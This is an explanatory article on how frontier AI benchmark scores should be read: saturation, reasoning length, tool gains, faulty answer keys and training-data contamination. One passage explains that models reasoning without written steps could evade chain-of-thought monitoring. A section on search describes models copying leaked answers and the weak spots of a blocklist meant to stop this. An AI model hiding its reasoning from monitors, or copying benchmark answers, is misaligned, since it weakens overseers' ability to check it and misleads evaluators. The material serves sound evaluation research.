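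Forecasters therefore cannot reliably predict how long a test will stay hard from a score near zero. In spring 2026, someone extrapolating from the ARC-AGI-3 scores of Opus 4.6 (0.50%) and GPT-5.5 (0.43%) would have predicted no progress on the test.

GPQA Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 now barely distinguish the best new models. On ARC-AGI-2, the top models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are within two points of each other. GPT-6 Astra's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 leaves almost no room for improvement, and Astra and Opus 5.5 tied on TheoPhysEval when neither could search the web. Scores can still rise on HLE without tools and on ARC-AGI-3 with its standard setup. Artificial Analysis presumably chose CritPt's 40 hardest problems so that its test would still separate the leading models.

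Some of these tests still show large differences between models below the top. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, score almost the same on ARC-AGI-2, at 83.9% and 81.7%. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize lists Sonnet at 72.4% and Inkling at 2.6%. Some of that gap could come from the setup, but a buyer could not have predicted it from the ARC-AGI-2 scores alone.

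## How much do longer thinking and tools change the score?

Written reasoning can double a model's score. On fairly easy contest mathematics problems, Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% right when it had to answer at once and 91% when it could reason in writing first. Search and code have added less on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), between 4 and 11 percentage points for recent models. On some logic puzzles, though, code alone has added up to 40 points. Combining several attempts at each question also helps, and recently raised Google's score on HLE by about four points.

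### Answering at once

Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, measured what models can do without written reasoning. The main test had 907 problems, mostly from American middle-school and Hungarian high-school contests. Each prompt contained ten solved examples, the new problem and an instruction to reply with only the number. With Anthropic's models, Greenblatt also supplied the start of the reply, "Answer:", so the model had to continue with the number.

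One problem asks in how many ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs. The first tentacle has seven possible partners, the next free one has five and the next has three, so the answer is 7 × 5 × 3 = 105. Opus 4.5 got this right. It got the number of three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11 wrong (there are eight). In both cases it saw the problem five times before answering, which helps some models:

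| Model | Problem shown once | Problem shown five times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.9% | 11.4% |
| GPT-4 | 16.6% | 16.5% |
| GPT-4o | 19.2% | 19.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4% | 46.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 31.0% |

The best score rose from 11% to 47% between GPT-3.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but a model's score doesn't closely follow its general strength. For example, GPT-5.2 came out seven months after Opus 4 and scored ten points lower.

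Meaningless text helps about as much as repetition. With the numbers 1 to 300 added after the problem, Opus 4.5 scored 51.0%, and 300 words of dummy Latin did equally well. A model processes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can do before it answers. Extra tokens don't raise that limit, but they let the model do more calculations in parallel. Greenblatt also told the model to expect the extra text without including it, and the score stayed at 45.8%, so the wording of the prompt doesn't explain the gain.

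Earlier models needed special training to do this. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) taught models to use rows of dots to solve two hard algorithmic tasks, and found that the training worked only with very specific, detailed feedback. Greenblatt found that repetition helped unmodified commercial models, starting with Claude 3 Opus.

Safety researchers track how well models reason without writing out their steps because they want to monitor models by reading their written reasoning. If a model can work out a plan without writing it down, this monitoring could miss the plan. Opaque serial depth, a measure from Google DeepMind, is the longest chain of computation a model can complete without passing through something people can interpret, such as written text. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to estimate how much of this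 depth a given model design allows. Redwood wants AI companies to share this kind of information about their models.

Models can also reason without writing out steps on questions outside mathematics. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026), models had to chain two or three facts together and answer immediately. A question might ask which element has an atomic number equal to the mathematician Euler's age at death. The model has to find 76 and then osmium without writing down the 76. Accuracy again rose smoothly with filler text and repetition.

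In late 2025, the best models still had a modest ability to solve problems without written reasoning. When they answered at once, they failed about half of a set of mostly easy school problems, so they would need written reasoning for most HLE mathematics. Newer models may do better.

### Do longer answers do better?

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* groups several reasoning models' HLE answers by length, with each group covering lengths twice those of the group before. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of length, so each doubling added about the same number of points. Going from 8,000 tokens to 16,000 therefore adds about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, but takes eight times as many extra tokens. Accuracy stopped rising at 2¹⁴ (16,384) tokens, and longer answers were less accurate.

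The makers concluded that a larger reasoning budget isn't always best. That may be true, but the chart can't show it, because the groups contain different questions. Suppose a model writes 8,000 tokens on each medium question and gets 30% right, and writes 32,000 on each hard question and gets 15% right. The longer answers score lower, but the model might have got only 5% of the hard questions right if it had stopped at 8,000 tokens. In that case, the extra thinking tripled its score on them.

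The rising part of the curve has the same weakness. Some of the short answers are presumably to questions like the one about hummingbird tendons, where a model either knows the fact or guesses, and longer thinking wouldn't necessarily have improved them.

*HyperLogic* comes closer to a fair comparison. Besides its hardest tier, it has a Base tier of 195 puzzles, which the researchers split into thirds according to how often seven models failed them. The table gives the median number of reasoning tokens for three of the models:

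| Model | Easiest third, correct | Hardest third, correct | Hardest third, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 7,400 | 73,400 | 9,500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11,400 | 31,900 | 18,600 |
| GLM-5.3 | 32,300 | 63,700 | 67,800 |

All three models wrote much more on hard puzzles than on easy ones, even when they got both right. Among the hardest puzzles, Opus 5's wrong answers were much shorter than its correct ones, which suggests that it often stopped too early. GLM-5.3's wrong answers were slightly longer. (The thirds still contain puzzles of varying difficulty, so some of the original problem remains.)

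Some long reasoning is wasted. GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each wrote an average of more than 6,000 tokens after drafting a complete answer, about nine times as many as Kimi K3. In 99 of its 585 runs, GLM-5.3 hit its limit of 131,000 tokens without giving a usable answer. Those runs count as long wrong answers, although some might have been right with a higher limit.

### Paying for more effort

A better way to measure the value of thinking is to give the same model the same questions at different effort settings. Anthropic did this with the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six proofs. Claude Mythos 5 scored 98.3% at low effort, using about 42,000 tokens per attempt. Extra-high effort used 2.4 times as many tokens, about 100,000, and raised the score by 1.5 points to 99.8%. The model had little room to improve because it could already solve nearly everything at low effort.

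Models have far more room to improve on the text-only HLE questions, but Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* shows Claude Opus 5 gaining only half a point there from the last step up in effort, which could be chance. Effort mattered much more on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6 Astra scored 27.5 points higher at maximum effort than with no extra reasoning.

High effort also takes time. Anthropic warns that users can't reproduce its no-tools HLE results for Mythos 5 through its public API, because some questions take longer than the API's one-hour limit.

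### Several attempts at one question

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested what happens when models can keep returning to a question. The researchers, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, gave 100 HLE questions to six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, without tools or answer choices. They allowed five million tokens per question, counting both what the model read and what it wrote, while published HLE tests typically allow about 64,000. When the text got too long, the model summarised its earlier work and carried on. It could also submit up to 999 answers.

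Scores on HLE kept rising as the number of tokens went well beyond the usual limit. This is consistent with the peak at 16,000 tokens, because McFadyen and colleagues cited that peak and capped each stretch of reasoning at 16,000. The model used the extra tokens for more stretches, in which it could revise its answer or try a different approach.

In half of the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right. This raised scores more on HLE than on most of the other tests. Such feedback is unrealistic, because someone asking a model a hard question normally can't confirm when a guess is right. The other runs confirmed only that the answer had been saved, which is closer to an exam.

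The researchers also compared one long attempt with several shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. Separate attempts helped most on HLE and on HealthBench, a medical test. Neither test involves files or programs that a model builds as it works, so starting again loses little work. An early mistake in one attempt also can't carry over to the next.

Comparing Google's Deep Think with the ordinary Gemini model of the same version gives a rough idea of what parallel reasoning adds in a commercial product. Deep Think scored higher on HLE by 13.2 points for Gemini 2.5, 3.5 for Gemini 3 and 4.0 for Gemini 3.1. Parallel reasoning seems to have added less as the ordinary models improved, perhaps because they learned to try several approaches within a single attempt. But the scores don't all come from the same tester, and Deep Think may differ from the ordinary models in other ways.

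### HLE with and without tools

The table compares scores for the same models. The figures for Deep Think and Fable 5.1 come from their developers' own tables, and the rest come from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, which copies other companies' published scores. The last column is the gain divided by the share of questions the model missed without tools.

| Model | No tools | With tools | Gain in points | Share of misses recovered |
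|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 51.4% | 7.0 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Deep Think | 48.4% | 53.4% | 5.0 | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 | 16% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 | 13% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 | 10% |

Each gain is a net figure, since a model with tools can also get questions wrong that it would have got right without them. The models also had different token limits. According to a summary of its system card, Mythos Preview could use up to three million tokens per question with tools and condensed its earlier work every 50,000 tokens. Mythos 5 had a limit of one million and didn't condense its work. The smaller limit may be why Mythos 5 scored slightly lower than Mythos Preview with tools, despite scoring 2.2 points higher without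 them.

Other scores with tools have no matching score without tools. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* ranks 16 models, with scores from 11.9% to 70.0%. The top score, for Kimi K3.1 Pro at maximum effort, comes from its developer Moonshot's launch table, and the entry doesn't record the test setup.

### Which questions gain from search, and which from code?

Search helps when a question depends on a rare fact or method that someone has published. One HLE question gives a verse from the Psalms in Hebrew and asks for all the syllables that end in a consonant, based on recent research into a medieval pronunciation tradition. A model with search can find the pronunciation rules, though it still has to apply them to the verse.

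Code helps when a question is hard because it takes a lot of calculation. Another HLE question describes a random process on a network of points joined by lines, and asks which of five families of networks make the process eventually visit every possible state equally often. A model can write a short program that tries the process on small networks. If some states come up more often than others on one network, the model can rule out every family that contains it. This doesn't prove that the remaining option is right, but the model can answer a multiple-choice question without a proof.

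Tools probably add only 4 to 11 points on HLE because its makers tried to keep out questions that a quick search or a program could answer.

*HyperLogic*'s hardest puzzles are the opposite case, since they depend on searches too large to write out. Seven models tried the 100 puzzles three times each, first directly and then in a sandbox, an isolated computer with internet access where they could write and run programs for up to three hours:

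| Model | Direct answer | Code sandbox | Gain in points | Sandbox with logic library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.6% | 55.7% | 40.1 | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.7% | 40.3% | 26.6 | 45.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 12.0% | 39.3% | 27.3 | 38.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.3% | 26.0% | 16.7 | 20.0% |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 5.0% | 26.0% | 21.0 | 33.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.0% | 41.3% | 37.3 | 43.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 3.0% | 20.7% | 17.7 | 31.3% |

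Every model gained at least 16.7 points with the sandbox. Most of them wrote ordinary Python programs that listed the possible cases and threw out those that broke a rule.

Even so, the best model failed more than 40% of the puzzles. A program can search millions of cases without error, but the model first has to turn several pages of Chinese prose into exact rules. If it misreads a rule, the program solves the wrong puzzle. Models did worst, at 15.3%, on puzzles that require finding a smallest set of conditions that together cause a contradiction.

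The last column shows the results when models also had the software library that the researchers used to compute the official answers. Five models improved and two got worse. DeepSeek V4 Pro used the library more often than any other model and lost six points, so a better tool can lower a score if the model doesn't use it well.

### When search finds the answer itself

HLE's questions are public, so a model with search may come across the official answers. Mythos 5 gained 5.5 points from tools, or about 137 questions, and copying just 25 answers it didn't know would account for a full point of that gain.

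A score alone can't show whether a model researched an answer or copied it, because both turn a wrong answer into a right one. The tester has to look at which pages the model opened. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) examines this on six sets of medical questions, including HLE's. Most of the experiments use Tongyi Deep Research, an open system that reveals its search queries, the pages it visits and its reasoning. Outsiders can rarely run this check on a commercial product that hides its working. The researchers also tested the system's underlying language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, without the full research system.

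Anthropic's published blocklist for Mythos 5 has just over 40 entries, and their variety suggests that HLE's questions have spread widely. Some entries cover whole websites, including the sites of HLE's makers, several homework-help services and Hugging Face, where people share AI datasets. Others cover single pages known to discuss the exam, such as a Hacker News thread, two posts on X, a podcast episode and several research papers.

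The software removes the slashes from each web address, converts it to lower case and blocks it if it contains any entry on the list. This crude matching can block unrelated sites. For example, the entry "hf.co", a short address for Hugging Face, also blocks any site whose name ends in "hf.com". The matching also misses new copies of the questions at unlisted addresses.

Claude Opus 4.6 reads the record of every run and may still catch such a case. Anthropic then marks the answer as wrong, which may be slightly harsh because the model might have solved the question anyway. The system card doesn't include the number of re-marked answers, so readers can't tell how much the check changed the score.

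### Do stronger models need tools less?

On HLE, the gain from tools has tended to shrink as models improved, from 10.8 points for GPT-5.5 to 4.1 for Fable 5.1. This is partly because a stronger model has fewer wrong answers left to fix. As a share of the questions missed without tools, the gain has fallen less steadily. It was 18% for both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, although GPT-5.5 had a far lower score without tools. Errors in the official answers also limit the gain.

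On the logic puzzles, by contrast, Opus 5 had the highest score without tools and also gained the most from the sandbox. Turning a long text into a correct program takes much of the same skill as solving the puzzle directly, so a stronger model can benefit more from using code.

Unlike code, search mainly supplies facts, and stronger models have usually memorised more of them. In the physics test by Chandra and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra solved three more of the 50 problems with web search, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved no more than it did without it. So stronger models probably need search less, at least on questions about published knowledge, but there is little sign that they need code less.

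Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on HLE with tools. Its no-tools score is missing, and only a rough guess is possible because tools raise some models' scores more than others'. If tools added as little as they did for Fable 5.1, it would score about 70% without them, and if they added as much as they did for GPT-5.5, about 63%.

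## How many of the answer keys are wrong?

Auditors have found faults in anywhere from about 15% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) to 43% of its text-only physics questions. The figure depends on the subject, who does the checking and what they count as a fault. Even at the lowest estimate, a model could answer every question correctly and score only about 85%.

### Why hard tests collect errors

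One HLE physics question describes four distant stars as two observers see them, and asks for the value of

(1 − cos θ₁₄) / (1 − cos θ₃₄),

where each θ is the angle between two of the stars. The official answer was −√2. That can't be right, because a cosine is never greater than 1, so neither the top nor the bottom of the fraction can be negative. The writer had done the algebra correctly and slipped in the last line of arithmetic. The answer is 2 − √2, or about 0.59.

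This example comes from *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an audit by physicists, most of them at Yale. Most wrong answers are harder to spot. Usually someone has to redo the whole problem, which can take hours, and only a handful of people may know the subfield well enough to do it. HLE's five-minute reviews were far too short for that.

HLE's filter raised the share of questions with wrong official answers, because these questions nearly always passed it. As models improve and solve more of the sound questions, the faulty ones also make up a growing share of the answers marked wrong.

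Ansari and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol up to five attempts at each of HLE's 202 text-only physics questions, allowing tools only on the fifth. Physicists then examined the 98 questions on which no attempt was marked correct. They found a fault in the question or its official answer in 86 cases, a marking error in four, and a mistake by the model in the other eight.

Those 86 questions are 43% of the 202. The true share could be higher, since nobody checked the 104 questions that the model got right. But 43% may also be too high. The reviewers were PhD students who saw the model's answer and an AI-written preliminary review before they decided, which may have swayed them towards the model. They also found the decisions hard. Across the four physics tests the team audited this way, two reviewers of the same question disagreed 29% of the time, and a third had to settle it.

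The 43% also includes ambiguous wording and missing assumptions, while the 16% in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* includes only faulty official answers.

### The dispute over biology and chemistry

FutureHouse, a research group that builds AI agents for science, released the first widely reported audit of HLE in July 2025. It used its own literature-searching agent, Crow, and independent specialists to check the official answers to the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions against published research (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

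The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* also reports that FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of the questions. An error rate of 29% means about 93 wrong answers, or less than 4% of the full exam, so these errors alone would lower a perfect model's score by less than four points.

A published finding that contradicts an answer key is good evidence of an error but doesn't prove one. Papers can be wrong, and a specialist who writes an exam question may know of a later result that overturned them. FutureHouse also stood to gain from a high error count, because it showed how much its agent could catch.

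Phan and colleagues, who made HLE, responded with their own estimates in a revised version of their preprint. They estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the official answers across the whole exam. For biology, chemistry and health, where several reviewers looked at each question, the estimate was about 18%. It would have been 25% if one dissenting reviewer had been enough to count a question as disputed.

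The counting rule therefore explains much of the gap between the two sides. Suppose three reviewers check a sound question, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly disputing it. The chance that at least one disputes it is 14%, but the chance that two or more do is less than 1%. Requiring agreement therefore removes most of these false alarms, which suggests that 25% may be too high. But it also misses real errors that only one reviewer knows enough to notice, and these are probably common on an exam this specialised, so 18% may be too low.

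### What happened when Alibaba repaired the exam

The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), checked all 2,500 questions and rewrote part of the exam. The work comes from Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models.

In the first stage, outside experts judged each question, its official answer and its explanation. Several AI models also attempted each question eight times, and a large disagreement with the official answer could prompt another review. Alibaba's own reviewers then confirmed 641 questions without changes.

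The second stage dealt with questions that seemed faulty but repairable. Two independent teams of experts each proposed a correction, AI models suggested others, and Alibaba's reviewers chose among these or combined them, producing 1,170 revised questions. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain, because the experts disagreed or nobody available knew enough to decide. Undecided answers were especially common in physics, engineering and the humanities.

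It would be wrong to conclude that three quarters of HLE is faulty because only 641 questions passed unchanged. In some of the revised questions only the explanation was wrong, and explanations don't affect scores. Zhai and colleagues therefore tested seven models on the text-only questions and separately reported the ones where they had changed the question or the answer:

| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
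|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The models gained roughly 8 to 12 points on the whole exam and 30 to 40 points on the changed questions. The errors had lowered every model's score but had not affected their ranking.

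These gains imply that Alibaba made changes that could affect scores, to either the question or the answer, in about a quarter of the text-only exam. Apart from chance, unchanged questions add nothing to the gain, so the share of questions changed should equal the gain on the whole exam divided by the gain on the changed questions. That share is 26% for GPT-5.2 (9.95 / 38.04) and four other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

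Not all of those changes corrected a wrong answer. In computer science, 95% of the faults in the question text were problems with notation, formatting or terminology, and a model can often understand a question despite these. However, the 26% excludes any errors among the 689 uncertain questions.

### Did the models help to write their own answer key?

After the repairs, every model did better on the changed questions than on the exam as a whole. GPT-5.2, for instance, got 52.5% of the changed questions right and 43.3% overall. This gap has two plausible explanations with very different implications.

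The first is that many of these questions were never especially hard. They got into HLE because the official answer was wrong, which made models seem to fail. Models can solve them fairly often once the answer is corrected.

The second is that the repairs moved the official answers towards those that models already give. The models that proposed corrections saw earlier models' responses to the same question. Models also chose between candidate repairs and audited the results. Human experts made the final decisions, and Zhai and colleagues say that they treated the models' output only as supporting evidence. But an expert who is unsure about a hard question may well accept a plausible answer that several models gave. If that answer is wrong, it still becomes the official one, and every model that gives it gains a mark.

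Some of the repairs are convincing. One question described a patient with complete paralysis of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most of the eye's movements. The original answer for the site of the damage was the reticular formation, a network that runs through the brainstem. The revised answer is the midbrain, which contains the nerve's nucleus.

Another repair is more debatable. In speculative decoding, a technique for speeding up language models, a draft model proposes tokens and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question asked how often the target accepts when the same model plays both parts. The acceptance probability is

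min(1, P_target / P_draft),

and the two probabilities are equal, so Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 1. The question's writer had said slightly less than 1, because graphics chips do the calculation differently in the two roles and produce slightly different rounding errors. That is true of real hardware. The revised answer is right in theory, but the original was written by someone who evidently knew how these systems behave in practice, and the better repair might have been to specify which of the two the question meant.

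Alibaba also had an interest in the results because it sells one of the tested models, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, but there is no sign that this helped the model. Qwen gained 8.2 points, less than four of its six rivals did, and DeepSeek gained the most. The paper is also inconsistent about DeepSeek's gain, giving it as 11.5 points in one place and 10.8 in another. It lists identical original scores for Qwen and Claude Opus 4.5 in both parts of the table, which looks like a copying error.

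HLE-Verified is good evidence that faults in HLE lower models' scores by several points. It is weaker evidence for the exact size of the effect. Measuring that would require a second repair of the test by experts who hadn't seen any model's answer.

### How errors limit the highest possible score

Let e be the share of questions with wrong official answers, t the share of questions that a model really answers correctly, and g its chance of giving the same wrong answer as the key. If the faulty questions are otherwise no harder or easier than the rest, its published score will be

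(1 − e)t + eg.

If 15% of the official answers are wrong and the model never matches any of them, a model with a true accuracy of 60% scores 51% (0.85 × 60%), and a perfect model scores 85%. Progress also looks slower than it is, because each ten-point gain in true accuracy adds only 8.5 points to the score.

The last column of this table applies the same formula in reverse to the highest published no-tools score, 60.9% for Claude Fable 5.1:

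| Wrong answers in the key | Highest possible score | True 60% appears as | 60.9% would really be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 57% | 64% |
| 15% | 85% | 51% | 72% |
| 20% | 80% | 48% | 76% |
| 30% | 70% | 42% | 87% |

The 30% row is probably too pessimistic for HLE as a whole. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, so unless it reproduced some of the wrong answers, the key can't be wrong on more than about 26% of the exam. On the same assumption, a 15% error rate would mean that Fable 5.2 solved 87% of the correctly keyed questions with tools. The maximum score would then be 85%, less than 11 points above its current score, and the outcome of a contract on a score of 90% would depend on the answer key as much as on the model.

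Models sometimes match a faulty key. In the Yale audit, Gemini 3.1 Pro without tools averaged 41.0% on all 202 physics questions, or about 83 correct. On the 116 questions left after the physicists removed the faulty ones, it averaged 64.9%, or about 75 correct. It therefore matched the key on about eight of the 86 removed questions, or about 9%. At that rate, a perfect model would score just over 86%, instead of 85%, on a test with errors in 15% of its key.

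### What if a model scores above the limit?

If the key is wrong on 15% of the questions, a model that gets every other question right scores 85% on those alone. To score 88%, it must also match the official answer on at least a fifth of the faulty questions.

This could have an innocent explanation. The error estimate may be too high, or the questions counted as faulty may include ambiguous ones where the model happened to choose the writer's interpretation. A model may also have learned the same mistake as the question's writer from the same textbook, and on multiple-choice questions it may have guessed the answer in the key.

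The model may also have seen the answers, which would be more worrying. Wrong keys help detect this because a model is unlikely to reach them by solving the problem. The correct answer to the problem about the four stars is 2 − √2. A model that gives the key's answer, −√2, has either made the same mistake as the writer or learned the key. If it matched wrong keys on dozens of unrelated questions, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation.

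Alibaba's results allow a rough version of this test. A model that had memorised HLE's answers should score well on the changed questions under the original key and badly after the repairs. All seven models did the opposite, scoring 8% to 20% before and 43% to 53% after. This is fairly strong evidence that the leading models of early 2026 hadn't memorised the whole key, though they could have learned parts of it. Nobody has published the same comparison for the models that have passed 50% since then.

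### FrontierMath had errors in 42% of its problems

FrontierMath also had many errors, even though expert mathematicians wrote and vetted its problems, so short reviews can't fully explain HLE's errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed five in Tiers 1 to 3, and corrected 12 and removed seven in Tier 4.

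Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that all models' scores rose but their rankings stayed broadly similar. Alibaba's revision of HLE showed the same pattern.

The 19 faulty problems in Tier 4 were 38% of the original 50. If each of those faults had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a model that answered every problem correctly would have scored 62%. In OpenAI's results for the corrected version, GPT-6 Astra missed only one problem.

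That score also means that at most one of the 41 answers in the key can still be wrong, unless Astra made the same mistakes as the problem writers or had seen their answers. Claude Fable 5, whose developer did not have OpenAI's access to the problems, matched the key on 36, so by the same reasoning at most five answers can be wrong.

### Physics tests where the model knew better

The low scores on CritPt, the research-level physics test, now look doubtful too. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5.6 Sol 32.3% on the test's 70 challenges. The official solutions are secret, so the physicists working with Ansari and colleagues solved 56 of the challenges themselves and marked the model against their own answers. Sol scored 82.6% on the original questions and 87.5% after the physicists repaired 19 challenges and dropped two.

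The selection of challenges for review can't explain the gap. If Sol had failed all 14 challenges that the physicists didn't review, its score before the repairs would still have been 66%, twice the official figure. Either the official marking counts many correct answers as wrong or the physicists were too generous. They were allowed to use AI tools, which might have made their solutions more like the model's.

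Anthropic's results favour the first explanation. Anthropic obtained separate expert corrections to 31 of the problem statements, and Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on the corrected version. So the 5.7% score at CritPt's launch is weaker evidence that the problems are hard than it seemed at the time.

Some of the faults were small omissions. One challenge asked for the lowest energy of a grid of interacting quantum spins, to three decimal places, without specifying which of two common conventions to use for the strength of a spin. The conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four, so a model could do the physics correctly and still have an even chance of being marked wrong.

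Sous (2026), in *Is Physics Dead?*, notes that GPT-6 Astra did no better on CritPt than GPT-5.6 Sol. This could mean that models have stopped improving or that CritPt's answer key contains errors. Errors in the key seem much more likely, because Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems in TheoPhysEval, a newer physics test by Chandra and colleagues.

That near-perfect score depended on correcting the answer key. Chandra and colleagues first marked several of Astra's correct answers wrong because the human solutions contained errors, which the model's answers exposed. If, say, four of those errors had gone unnoticed, Astra would have scored 90% instead of 98%, and readers would have blamed the model for the difference.

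Such errors can survive because few people could check the official answers, and fewer would have a reason to. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) reprints a sample question that asks for a family of one-dimensional quantum systems that pumps fermion parity, which records whether the number of particles is odd or even. The question then asks about the critical theory at one special point and what happens when that theory is disturbed. Even a physicist from a neighbouring field would need considerably longer than a specialist to solve a typical problem in the set.

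Checking an answer key against a strong model can miss mistakes that the model shares with the question's writer, because reviewers look again only when the model's answer differs from the key. The corrections therefore tend to raise the score of the model that prompted them. Reviewers could reduce this bias by also checking a random sample of the questions where the model's answer matched the key. The Yale team in effect did this for CritPt by reviewing every challenge it selected, whatever the model had answered.

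## Does a high score show that the model can reason?

Not by itself. A model can get a question right by working out the answer, by recalling a fact that settles it, or by remembering the answer because it met the question in training. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar distinction and notes that many tests of reasoning also accept answers that a model has merely retrieved. Testers need other evidence to tell these explanations apart:

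| Explanation | Test | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The model had met the question | Compare public questions with private ones of equal difficulty | It scores higher on the public ones |
| It recalled a fact | Ask questions that need only common knowledge | Its lead over less knowledgeable models shrinks |
| It reasoned | Change the question so that the right answer changes | Its answer changes to match |

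The earlier question was how many numbers below a million have digits that add up to 27. A model that has memorised the answer can give 55,252 without counting anything. If the tester changes 27 to 26, the right answer becomes 54,747. A model that can do the counting will usually get both right, while one that has only memorised the first answer will probably get the second wrong.

### How do test questions get into training data?

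Developers train models on text from the web, which includes published tests and the pages that discuss them. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) describes how private test questions can also end up in training data. To test a commercial model, someone has to send it the questions, and the company that runs the model can log them and train on them later.

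Keeping questions private doesn't solve the whole problem either. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) calls exposure "derivative" when the questions never leaked but their source material is in the training data. For example, if doctors write a private test from published case reports, a model may recall the reports. Exposure is "distributional" when the questions are new but follow a pattern so common in the training data that the model can answer without the intended reasoning. Training on many invented ARC-style puzzles could have this effect.

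Many test makers put a canary string, a long random code, in their files. Developers can search their training data for the code and remove any document that contains it. If a model can complete the code from its first few characters, it has almost certainly trained on a page that included it. But neither check catches a question that a blogger has copied without the code. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) mentions a stronger method called DyePack, which plants random markers in a test before its release. HLE's wrong official answers happen to work as similar markers, and the early-2026 models in Alibaba's audit rarely gave them.

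Researchers can also check whether a model behaves as if it has seen the test questions before. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had to guess hidden parts of test questions. All three guessed right more often on existing tests than on newly generated ones. This suggests that they had seen some of the older questions, though the older tests may instead be easier to guess.

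### Comparing public and private questions

HLE's private questions should allow a fair comparison, since Phan and colleagues describe them as equal in quality and difficulty to the public ones. But no one has published scores on them yet, and in September 2026 the Center for AI Safety moved some of them into HLE-Rolling, so the moved questions are no longer very useful as a check.

Without private scores, outsiders can only calculate how much memorisation it would take to matter. If a model would score t on new questions and has memorised the answers to a share c of the public ones, chosen at random, its public score will be

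t + c(1 − t).

A model that would score 55% on new questions could score 60% on the public ones by memorising about 11% of the answers. A private set of 500 questions might not reveal this, because the margin of error on the difference between the public and private scores would be 4.7 points, almost as large as the five-point gap.

Public and private questions may also differ in difficulty. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, has 30 public questions and 112 private ones. Across 28 models, accuracy was 68.3% on the public questions and 72.0% on the private ones, the reverse of what leaks would produce. The public questions are probably harder, and a difference like that could hide a leak that raised public scores by three or four points.

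*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) uses a design that avoids this problem. The researchers, who work at Meta, tested 22 models on 820 private problems, then published 615 of them and kept the other 205 private. Those first results show how scores on the two sets compare when neither has been public. If a later model does unusually well on the published set alone, leaks are a likely reason.

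### The dispute over FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over access to test questions concerns FrontierMath. OpenAI commissioned 300 of its problems, but Epoch AI had agreed not to name OpenAI publicly without permission. Epoch AI disclosed the partnership only around the time OpenAI announced o3, which set a record on the test, and didn't explain then that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known that OpenAI was paying for them.

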